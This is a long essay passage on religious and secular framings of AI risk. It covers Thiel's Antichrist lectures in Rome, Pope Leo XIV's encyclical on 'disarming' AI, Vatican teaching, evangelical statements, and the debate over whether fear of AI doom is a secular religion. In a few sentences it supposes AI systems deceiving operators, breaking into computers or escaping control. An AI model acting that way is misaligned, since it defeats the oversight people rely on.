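When Robinson asked him about the United States, Thiel called it a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. He said American anti-communism held back a communist one-world state during the Cold War, but America is also the centre of globalization and could become the world state if things went wrong there. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him as saying in the leaked lectures that a power too weak to become the Antichrist probably isn't much good as a katechon.

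Thiel candidly accepts that the power holding back the Antichrist could become the Antichrist. He may well be right, since any power that can stop a world empire has to be strong enough to build one. But then arming that power also arms a possible tyrant, and Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, sells to the American government. Thiel concludes that presidential elections matter enormously, because the president might be either. He doesn't say how a voter could tell which. The best test his remarks provide is whether people can still refuse, leave or turn to a rival, and voters could apply it to a surveillance contractor as well as to a regulator.

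## Religious arguments for restraining AI

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on May 25, 2026. The encyclical, a papal teaching letter, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo wants governments and technology companies to restrain the technology.

Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended the right of industrial workers to fair wages and unions, while rejecting socialism. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI amounted to another industrial revolution. The comparison treats AI as a social problem that laws and organised workers can address. Industrialisation caused a great deal of suffering,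 but people could explain it and pass factory acts without appealing to prophecy.

### What Leo means by "disarmed"

Leo's statement that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed" made the news. He explained it at the encyclical's launch, in remarks reproduced in the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*. He said he had listened to scientists, engineers, teachers, politicians and families while preparing the encyclical. Some of what he heard troubled him, and he mentioned autonomous weapons and algorithms that can deny people health care, work or security on the basis of prejudiced data.

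Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI means taking away its power to dominate or exclude people, whether through a drone or a benefits system. He had already used the word broadly in his first days as pope, when he wished the world a peace that was both unarmed and disarming and asked journalists to disarm their words. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a Catholic News Service report carried by the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), lists the dangers as deeper inequality, weaker human relationships and concentrated power.

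Autonomous weapons and biased algorithms need different laws. Governments can limit autonomous weapons only by agreeing with other governments, since an army that gives them up alone may fear losing to one that hasn't. A patient denied treatment by an algorithm needs domestic law, such as a right to an explanation and to a decision by a human being, which any country can provide on its own. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes Leo's 42,000-word encyclical as a call for strict regulation, but what that would involve depends largely on which of these problems his readers have in mind.

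Leo admitted that "disarmed" was a forceful word, but said the gravity of the moment called for words capable of "awakening consciences and indicating paths forward for humanity". He shares the urgency of apocalyptic speakers but assumes that his listeners can still change course, which makes his argument comic rather than tragic in O'Leary's terms. None of the reasons he gave at the launch depends on the world ending.

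### What the Vatican thinks AI is

Leo inherited a fairly developed account of AI. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican offices published a long note called *Antiqua et Nova*. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that people should think of AI as a product of human intelligence, not as an artificial form of it. In its account, a human being understands things as a living body, among other people, and looks for truth and for God, while a machine performs tasks and produces outputs that resemble the results of understanding.

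The Vatican therefore holds that a machine cannot carry moral responsibility. If an algorithm unjustly refuses someone a job, the people who built, bought or relied on it are morally responsible.

A researcher who worries about losing control of AI could accept all of this and remain just as worried, because a system does not need to understand anything in the Vatican's sense to pursue a goal, deceive its operators or break into a computer. The two offices seem to have recognised this. In their discussion of weapons, they mention researchers who fear that AI poses an existential risk, and they say the danger deserves serious attention.

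In a passage on idolatry, the 2025 Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* recalls the psalm that mocks idols for having mouths and not speaking. It suggests that AI may be a more seductive idol because it does speak, or seems to, and briefly cites Revelation 13:15, where the image of the Beast receives breath so that it can talk. The note warns people against giving a manufactured object the trust that belongs to God, which in Christian teaching would be a sin even if history had no end. It does not claim that AI is the Beast or that the prophecy is coming true.

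Leo returned to the subject of idolatry on August 22, 2026, in a speech to the parliament of San Marino. Harici's *Five minutes to doomsday* quotes him opposing political and economic projects that claim to serve freedom but are "in truth enslaved to idols and power". He praised Thomas More, the English statesman who was executed rather than recant. Leo aimed the remark about idols at political and economic projects in general, though it also fits the technology industry.

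### International authority and subsidiarity

The Catholic position on the world state that Thiel fears is unusual, because popes have called for some kind of world authority since long before AI became a concern. John XXIII did so in 1963, arguing that separate states could no longer secure peace alone. Benedict XVI's *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) again called for a true world political authority, to deal with matters such as finance, disarmament, food and migration.

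Benedict said the authority would have to be bound by law and respect subsidiarity. Without subsidiarity, he warned, the governance of globalisation could produce a dangerous, tyrannical universal power.

That is very close to Thiel's fear, but Benedict drew a different conclusion from it. He thought the danger was a reason to divide authority among many levels, while Thiel doubts that such a division would survive an emergency. Benedict's principle doesn't resolve which of them is right. A global body that may act only where countries cannot still has to decide what countries cannot do, and it has an interest in concluding that they can do less and less. In practice, enforcing the principle would require a court, or at least a right of refusal.

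For most of the harms Leo named, though, subsidiarity is an argument against world government. A hospital, a school board or a national parliament can deal with a biased algorithm, for example.

### Thiel's lectures in Rome

Thiel gave his four Rome lectures between March 15 and 18, 2026, about two months before Leo signed the encyclical. Their location, a short walk from the Vatican, caused as much trouble as their content.

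The Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association and the Cluny Institute organised the lectures. CP24 (2026) reports that the association wants to make Catholicism "the cornerstone of national identity" in Italy. Early reports placed the lectures at the Angelicum, the pontifical university where the future Pope Leo researched his doctorate in the 1980s, but the Angelicum denied it would host them. The Catholic University of America, in Washington, said it was neither sponsoring nor hosting the event. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report published by PBS, that the Cluny Institute was "an independent initiative incubated at the university". The university had hosted Thiel for a talk on René Girard in 2023. nss magazine reports that a parish priest denied that one of Rome's churches might hold a Latin Mass in connection with the lectures.

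Both universities denied involvement, but neither said whether Thiel's theology was sound. The episode therefore mainly shows that Catholic institutions did not want people to think they endorsed his theology.

Individual Catholics were blunter. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, titled an essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent "American heresy: should Peter Thiel be burned at the stake?" In *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (Patheos, 2026), the Christian writer Gene Veith says that Benanti considers Thiel a heretic, but wonders whether the part about the stake is a joke.

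Benanti's main charge against Thiel is political. According to nss magazine, he reads Thiel's whole career as a heresy against the liberal consensus, and says that Thiel takes competition, technology and the individual, which he calls pillars of Western culture, and distorts them until they no longer support democracy. Christians have often described heresy as one truth pushed so far that it crowds out the others, and Benanti applies that idea to politics. He is using "heresy" figuratively. In Catholic law a heretic is a baptised person who obstinately denies a truth of the faith, and Benanti's main charge does not address whether Thiel has denied a Christian doctrine.

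An article in Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, called Thiel an "agent of chaos", The Daily Beast reports. An article quoted by Fortune (2026) accused him of wanting to replace democracy with a "superplutocracy" that would guard humanity against the Antichrist. It also claimed that his description of the Antichrist fits anyone who puts limits on progress, which goes further than Thiel's published essays do.

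Outside the Church, Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) suggest in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* that the theme may have suited a time when investors were anxious about an AI bubble. This may help explain the interest in the lectures, but it does not help in judging them.

### The theological objections

The fullest religious critics think that Thiel has misread his sources, and that he asks the gospel to do the work of foreign policy.

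In *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026), Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who holds a senior post in the Vatican's culture office, treats Thiel's move "from capital to sacred text" as the first thing to examine, because a man of technology and political money had arrived in Rome as an interpreter of the Apocalypse. In an interview with Le Grand Continent, Spadaro discusses a slide from Thiel's lectures that divided Christianity into two columns. The column for the katechon contained what Thiel calls "pagan Christianity", with the emperor Constantine, the Latin Mass, sacred violence, dynastic wealth and national conservatism. The column for the eschaton, or the end, contained "hyper-Christianity", with Mother Teresa, liberation theology, non-violence and a Church that gives up economic power.

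Spadaro finds the oppositions rigid and remarks that a scheme like this makes for handsome slides. It also has more serious problems. Paul's correspondents supposedly knew who or what the restrainer was, but they lived more than two centuries before Constantine and about fifteen centuries before the Latin Mass took the form traditionalists love, so they could not have had either in mind. The scheme also treats order and charity as alternatives, though many Christians have wanted both, including rulers who endowed hospitals and nuns who relied on the police.

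The theologian Wolfgang Palaver, a scholar of Girard, raises a different problem with the katechon. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* traces Thiel's lecture tour to a 2023 conference of Girard scholars in Paris. Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's work, but he had written about Schmitt as a critic. In work from the 1990s on Thomas Hobbes and the katechon, he argued that such a power restrains violence with violence, and so belongs to the same order it restrains. This is a serious fault for a follower of Girard, who thought the gospels had exposed the practice of keeping peace by sacrificing victims. A Christian might tolerate such a power as a lesser evil, but Palaver gives no reason to hope for one or help build it.

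Douglas Farrow, arguing from a more conservative position, objects that Thiel and Wolfe ignore Jesus Christ. The omission matters for interpretation as well as piety, because in 2 Thessalonians Christ defeats the lawless one. Without him, the katechon becomes the hero, and readers start asking which government, company or technology might take that role. Paul does not raise that question but tells his readers to stand firm and hold to what he taught them.

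Thiel and Wolfe cite Joseph Ratzinger, later Benedict XVI, as a witness to the end times. Ratzinger took Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist seriously and opened a well-known 1988 lecture in New York with it. He pointed out that Solovyov's Antichrist holds a doctorate in theology from Tübingen and has written a celebrated work of biblical scholarship. He was warning scholars that learned people can read scripture in a way that empties it of faith, and world government was not his subject. Ratzinger had taught at Tübingen himself, as had Hans Küng, the theologian whom Thiel and Wolfe think he suspected.

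In his 1977 book on eschatology, Ratzinger argued that the Kingdom of God is not a political programme and that Christians go wrong when they turn hope for it into one. This argument counts against utopian planners, as Thiel would like, but it counts equally against anyone who reads the end of history into a contest between Washington and Beijing. Ratzinger later called for a world political authority as Pope Benedict XVI, so he clearly did not think that every such authority would belong to the Antichrist.

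Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel "believes that this is a time for war, not for peace". Daniel Rober of Sacred Heart University, interviewed for the same publication, thinks Thiel's Antichrist comes from mid-twentieth-century anti-communist rhetoric, which had a strong following among Catholics. He adds that Thiel's ideas now look like scapegoating the left to make way for right-wing authoritarians. This origin is plausible, since Thiel himself describes American anti-communism as a katechon. The claim about authoritarians is harder to establish because it concerns the purpose of Thiel's ideas, and Rober offers little evidence of that purpose.

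### What religious readers find right in Thiel

A Catholic who wanted to defend Thiel could begin with the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. Much as Thiel does, it describes the Antichrist as a deception that offers people an apparent solution to their problems but requires them to abandon the truth. The Catechism also condemns millenarianism, especially in political movements that promise to achieve within history what only God can bring about beyond it.

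Pope Francis had similar suspicions, and recommended Benson's *Lord of the World* as a picture of what he called ideological colonisation, the pressure on poorer countries to adopt the values of richer ones. So Thiel is right that Christians have grounds to distrust a humanitarian who offers to unite the world on his own terms, but wrong to suggest that the Church has forgotten this.

But the Catechism's warning also applies to people who promise that machines will end scarcity, disease and perhaps death. They too are offering to complete history by human effort, and they mostly oppose the restraints that Leo wants. Thiel would need a reason to apply the warning only to people who want safety. His concern about state power is the beginnings of one, which is why his political argument is stronger than his theological one.

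Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, offers a simpler defence in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He argues that people should take Thiel seriously because he backed Facebook and SpaceX early and predicted the decline of American universities. That record is a fair reason to hear Thiel out on technology, but it has no obvious bearing on the meaning of a letter to the Thessalonians. Lonsdale is also Thiel's business partner rather than an independent judge. *Fortune*, which is much less friendly to Thiel, also grants that he argues with "genuine theological seriousness".

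### "Working for the Chinese Communists"

Five weeks after the encyclical appeared, Thiel said at Aspen that Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists." The audience laughed, according to the National Catholic Reporter, citing CNN.

The insult rests on an argument about the race to build advanced AI. American politicians may listen to Pope Leo, but China's leaders almost certainly will not, so his appeal, if it has any effect, will slow only the United States, the side Thiel wants to win. This argument doesn't depend on Leo's intentions, and Thiel did not claim they were bad.

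Put this way, Thiel's argument is an ordinary and reasonable objection to restraint by one country alone. Leo can reply that he asked all governments to act, but an appeal to everyone can still have unequal effects. Thiel must also assume that the restraint would make the United States lose its lead, and that this loss would be worse than whatever the restraint prevents. Those assumptions look plausible for a long halt to frontier research, but much weaker for a rule that insurers must let a person review refused claims, because American laboratories could obey it without delaying their next model. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for many public AI services, mostly to control what people can read.

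Thiel's remark is also hard to reconcile with his lectures. He says that a country restraining AI alone helps its enemies, and that if all countries restrain it together, they begin to form a world state. Together, these objections rule out nearly every form of restraint, which should make listeners suspicious of the argument. Thiel could avoid this problem by accepting a limited agreement between rivals who inspect one another and can withdraw, since that would slow both sides while leaving them as separate states.

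Faggioli thinks the remark reflects "the mentality of us being in a war", in which anyone who is not helping must be working for the enemy. David Gibson, of Fordham University, thinks Thiel simply resents anybody who limits what he wants. Rober points out that Thiel, as a Protestant, owes the pope no obedience, but he wants Thiel's criticism to rest on a fair account of what Leo has done. Rober worries more about Thiel's influence on Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert who used to work for Thiel and whose 2022 Senate campaign Thiel supported with $15 million.

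### AI as an idol, a demon or the Beast

Some believers look for the Antichrist in AI itself rather than among those who want to restrain it. They draw on Revelation 13, in which a speaking image demands worship and nobody can buy or sell without a mark on the hand or forehead. Readers have already identified the mark with barcodes, credit cards and implanted chips. AI seems to fit the passage better than any of these because it talks, but the many earlier identifications are a good reason to doubt a new one.

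People who use religious language about AI often mean different things by it. In 2014, Elon Musk used summoning a demon as a metaphor for the risk that engineers would create an AI they could not control. The charge of idolatry is usually about behaviour, so it can be true whether or not any god exists. It was close to literally true of Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in California to worship a godhead based on AI.

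Joe Allen is the best-known critic of this kind on the populist right. He covers transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human limits, for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. In *Dark Aeon* (2023), which has a foreword by Bannon, Allen treats transhumanism as a rival religion whose followers hope to build their own god. This is mainly a claim about what technologists believe and want, so readers can test it against technologists' books and speeches without taking a position on the supernatural.

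Other writers leave open the possibility that supernatural forces are involved. Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who joined the Orthodox Church, has asked whether a spiritual being might be using the internet to enter the world. The American writer Rod Dreher has compared AI to a Ouija board, and means it literally, as a warning about contact with evil spirits.

Whether people mean demons figuratively or literally matters for policy. Someone who speaks of demons figuratively can restate the worry as a problem of control, which engineers can work on. If an evil spirit really is speaking through a chatbot, no safety test will help, and the natural response is to stop using it. Kingsnorth similarly urges Christians to limit digital technology in their lives or give it up, much as monks renounce other things.

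The large evangelical bodies have been more moderate. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the biggest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI. Its resolutions do not bind local churches, but they show what delegates will vote for. The delegates based their position on the belief that God made humans in his image, and asked leaders to develop and regulate the technology with care. They also said they wanted to approach it with eschatological hope, avoiding both uncritical enthusiasm and fear. Here belief about the end times has a calming effect, because Christians who trust God with the outcome of history do not need to see each new invention as the final crisis.

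In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They wanted the United States to lead in AI and to build tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but they opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Apart from its references to faith, a secular AI safety organisation could have written the same letter.

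### Shared policies and different reasons

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a secular group concerned with existential risk, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories wanted governments to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, as well as Benanti and Bannon, who agree on little else. Bannon had also fought a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

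The groups that agree on restraining AI would respond differently if researchers proved that a superintelligent system would always obey its operators. Most people who oppose such a system because it might escape control would lose their main reason. Leo would still ask who the operators were, and whether the system left other people with work, power and company. A believer who sees the system as an idol might find it more dangerous, since people would have better grounds to trust it.

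Bostrom and Allen also disagree about what would count as losing the future. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He has long been sympathetic to transhumanism, and on this point he is closer to Thiel than to the religious critics of AI. Allen would consider it a catastrophe if people merged with machines, even if everyone survived and enjoyed it. A temporary ban suits both of them, but they would disagree about whether to lift it.

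## The charge that fear of AI catastrophe is a secular religion

Some critics, most of them secular, say that fear of AI catastrophe is a form of secular apocalypticism, a belief with the structure of an end-times faith but without God. Religious critics of AI similarly accuse technologists of worshipping a machine.

According to the strongest version of the charge, people in Christian countries expected for centuries that history would end in a crisis, followed by judgement and a perfect world. Some of their descendants stopped believing in God but still expect the crisis, and now think AI will cause it. This would explain why they speak so confidently about an event that has never happened, and why some of them arrange their whole lives around it.

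### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci gave the comparison its academic form, though he focused on hopes for AI rather than fears of it. In his paper *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: feeling alienated in the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and expecting purified bodies in which to live there. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI, and developed the idea in a book also called *Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

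In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci relies on ancient and modern texts. The ancient ones are Paul's letters, Revelation, and three Jewish works that most Bibles leave out: 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch. In these texts, good people suffer because of evil, but God will soon defeat it and found a kingdom free of it. The modern texts are mainly *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

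For Moravec and Kurzweil, the human body takes the role that evil has in ancient apocalyptic texts. We learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of dying. They expect machines to become far more intelligent than people, and people to copy their minds into machines and live forever. They think enough computing power would make it possible to simulate the dead so accurately that the copies would count as the same people. The minds in these machines would then spread through space until the universe was, in Kurzweil's phrase, "waking up".

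Geraci and Robinson (2019) add in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the biblical and technological stories both end in two stages. In Revelation, the Millennium comes first, and then God destroys the Earth and creates the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, technology first makes a paradise on Earth and then replaces biological life. Geraci and Robinson see an obvious influence here, but this parallel is weaker than those about immortality and resurrection because many secular forecasts also have an intermediate stage.

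Almost none of these writers believes in the God of the Bible. Geraci thinks they use themes of salvation because these carry authority with Western readers. This is more plausible because Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. Geraci also compares the West with Japan, where Shinto allows that objects can be sacred. Priests there performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and Geraci thinks this background helps explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life. The comparison is good evidence that religion affects how people receive a technology, but weaker evidence about where Moravec's forecast came from, because he also had a secular reason for it in Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

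Moravec and Kurzweil thought the machine future was both inevitable and good, so their books are closest to the religious hope for a perfect age. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone believes in a coming crisis, as apocalyptic religions do, but not in a perfect age after it. To extend Geraci's comparison to fear of AI, critics have had to look for parallels that fit both optimists and pessimists.

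### The parallels one by one

The best-known parallel is the decisive moment. Kurzweil calls it the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence very rapidly overtakes our own. Jeremy Nixon, who founded an AI hub called AGI House, said in May 2026 that AI and its capabilities were analogous to the Second Coming, according to La Nación's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*. On the fearful side, *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a documentary trailer in which a speaker calls AI "the last mistake" humanity will ever get to make. But many people who worry about AI expect a gradual loss of control with no single date, and the parallel doesn't fit them.

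Leaders of AI companies have supplied much of the language about a godlike being. Elon Musk has compared a superintelligent AI to a "digital god", and Sam Altman has said OpenAI is trying to build "a magic intelligence in the sky". *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres's article in Truthdig, collects these remarks along with one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the technology. Yudkowsky said he would give up humanity if that were the only reliable way to get "god-like things" that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that nobody faces this choice now.

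These are mostly metaphors for power, and the likeness to God goes no further. In apocalyptic writing, God judges people, rewards the faithful and ends injustice. In Nick Bostrom's well-known example, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, including its people, to make more paperclips. Like Browning's earthquake, this disaster would neither reward nor punish people for their conduct.

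The comparison with religion fits better on the choice between salvation and extinction, because the same people often believe in both. Altman was one of 25 people who signed up in 2018 with Nectome, a company that planned to preserve brains, and he told a reporter, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky puts the odds of that at 99.5 percent. Yet he began his career hoping to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* reports him saying that it is also our species' only bet for colonising the galaxies.

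End-times movements usually have a small group who understand what is coming. Geraci and Robinson say that Moravec and Kurzweil see themselves as leading the way to a future beyond humanity. Among those who fear AI, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists accepted this because they assumed the builders know best. That complaint about the reporting is fair, but every technical subject has a small group who understand it, and Coxon was citing his colleagues' views rather than a revelation.

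Belief in AI catastrophe can also shape a person's whole life. A speaker in the documentary trailer mentions knowing people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to reach high school. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has described young AI researchers at a lunch in Palo Alto who said they would never have a "bio baby" because it would distract them from their commitment to the AI of the future. Unlike the people described in the trailer, who dread the machines, these researchers were looking forward to them. Both reports are second-hand anecdotes, and we can't infer from them how common such attitudes are.

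Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, arranges many of these parallels into a story with six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, researchers who make superintelligence safe perform the rescue. Thelot gives scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second as another secular example, which shows how loose the pattern is, since almost any averted danger will match most of it. Thelot also argues that both the Christian and the AI story treat the cataclysm as necessary for paradise, but no one who campaigns to prevent the cataclysm can believe that.

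### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru explain the mixture of hope and fear differently. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that both come from one family of ideas, which they call TESCREAL after the initials of its members:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, a movement of the 1990s that looked forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds
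- singularitarianism, the belief that people will soon create superhuman intelligence and should help it along
- cosmism, which in its modern form is close to extropianism and expects humans to merge with technology
- rationalism, a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which makes improving the distant future a key moral priority.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. They say that transhumanism was developed by twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and that the other movements in the bundle grew up around it with many of the same members. They say that contempt for supposedly less intelligent people survives in these movements as an obsession with IQ. They also find a shared eschatology, in which AI will either solve all our problems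 or destroy us, depending on whether it has the right values. Billionaires who hold such views have backed them with tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres think this is why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any task.

Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability for the harm its systems already do. Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that companies should build tools for specific jobs, because nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose. This is a serious point about safety, and it doesn't depend on any historical link between transhumanism and eugenics.

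Fear of AI catastrophe does have historical links to the companies building AI. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was too careless, and some of their funding came from backers associated with that movement. Torres told Religion News Service, in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, that the bundle of ideologies is a "secular religion" large enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likewise compares the quarrel between people who want to halt AI and people who want to accelerate it to a fight between denominations.

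Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, accepts part of the charge. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers. In Brennan's view, Yudkowsky and Andreessen similarly share the assumptions that AI will help determine humanity's future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their disagreement baffling.

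But Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and some people work on preventing pandemics while giving a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Brennan also told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. However, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while, which complicates this objection.

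Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the concept "highly polemical" and says it ignores the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Torres replied that whether it is polemical is a matter of opinion and that more and more writers use the term, but wider use doesn't answer Lazar's objection that the concept ignores those strands.

Gebru and Torres have good evidence that a small, connected group of people shaped how Silicon Valley talks about superintelligence, but less reason to treat the group as sharing one creed. They count Peter Thiel among its wealthy adherents, though he calls Bostrom and Yudkowsky servants of the Antichrist. Some people also came to fear advanced AI in other ways. Geoffrey Hinton spent his career on neural networks before he left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers, and the evangelical pastors who wrote to Trump rejected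 transhumanism.

### Descent, motive and dismissal

People who call fear of AI catastrophe a religion may be making a historical claim, that the ideas descend from religious ones, or a psychological claim, that people believe in the danger because it meets a religious need. They may also mean that governments can ignore the warnings. Writers often shift between these claims, though the evidence for each is different.

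In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from a later book, Geraci makes the broad historical claim that the salvation promised by science and technology has its roots in Christian theology and its vision of a transformed cosmos. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the descent was direct. It finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation during the Industrial Revolution, and almost none in the decades after 1860, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. The nearest thing was some intellectuals' worry that coal would run out. Europeans were more Christian then than they are now, so if Christianity alone produced such fears, they should have been common among the Victorians. Individual writers did express them, including the English novelist Samuel Butler, who had given up plans to become a clergyman.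 In 1863 he published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper predicting that machines would come to rule over people.

The best evidence for the psychological claim comes from Torres's own life. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith, and has said that transhumanism then filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from the movement. Their testimony is honest and useful, but it concerns one person. Torres goes further and says that twentieth-century atheists invented the whole bundle because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion provides. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

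*The AI doomers are not making an argument* makes a milder psychological claim, that belief in AI doom is a complete worldview with its own assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence. Its writer, who trained in philosophy, was surprised by how hard it was to weigh the case for doom against the case that AI is a normal technology like electricity. Each case seemed convincing until the writer considered the other. On this account, people who expect no catastrophe also have a worldview, so the observation is much less useful for discrediting one side.

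Thelot's essay dismisses the warnings because they resemble older prophecies, concluding that they matter less for policy than for what they reveal about very old, buried fears. This conclusion depends on a further premise, that the resemblance is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Palladium expressly avoids that premise and says that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately. Geraci likewise says that the religious content of Moravec's and Kurzweil's books matters whether or not their predictions are accurate. In *Engineering Prophecies* he does doubt their predictions, but partly on technical grounds, because he thinks the step from a machine that answers emails to a godlike one is bigger than its proponents admit.

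### The "cult" in Washington

Opponents of AI regulation have mostly used the dismissive version of this charge. In June 2023 Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". A week earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that compared the threat from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes him as replying that a "cult" had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors and had developed "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs". He said its members sounded extreme because they had "whipped themselves into a frenzy", not because they had secret knowledge.

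Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023) reports. He wanted the law to let AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can".

"Cult" is a stronger word than "religion" because it suggests a leader whom members obey and a group that punishes dissent. Brennan's description of the San Francisco area scene doesn't sound much like that. Brennan has regularly been to parties where about half of the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, and has some friends who work at Anthropic and others who consider the company part of the problem. Brennan calls this a very weird social environment, which seems right, but a cult would not normally invite people from both sides of such a dispute.

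Andreessen took the accusation further in April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. On the day of the attack, Andreessen posted a photograph of the murderous cult leader Charles Manson and wrote that people who spread an "apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence. He had earlier accused his opponents of being wrong and overexcited, but now he was suggesting that courts might hold them liable for what they say. Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction".

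Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave the fullest recent version of this charge on Fox News in September 2026. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him calling effective altruism "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He says it dominates the AI laboratories and has prophesied since the early 2000s that AI will end humanity. He contrasts people who want "to create a machine god" with those who want to use AI to create jobs and American prosperity.

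Sankar also says that the prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality". This claim is about machines, so he would need technical evidence for it whether or not his opponents belong to a cult, and the Townhall column quotes none. The column also argues that existing laws against fraud, hacking and discrimination already cover much of the real harm, and that Congress should not let "speculative fiction" grow into a permanent regulatory system.

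Some conservatives object less to the fear being religious than to its being the wrong religion. The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) accuses the movement of "moral madness" and recommends "spiritual sanity, not policy panic". A reader who agreed would be turning from one faith to another, so the word "religion" can hardly be as insulting to this audience as it is to Sankar's.

### Doom as advertising

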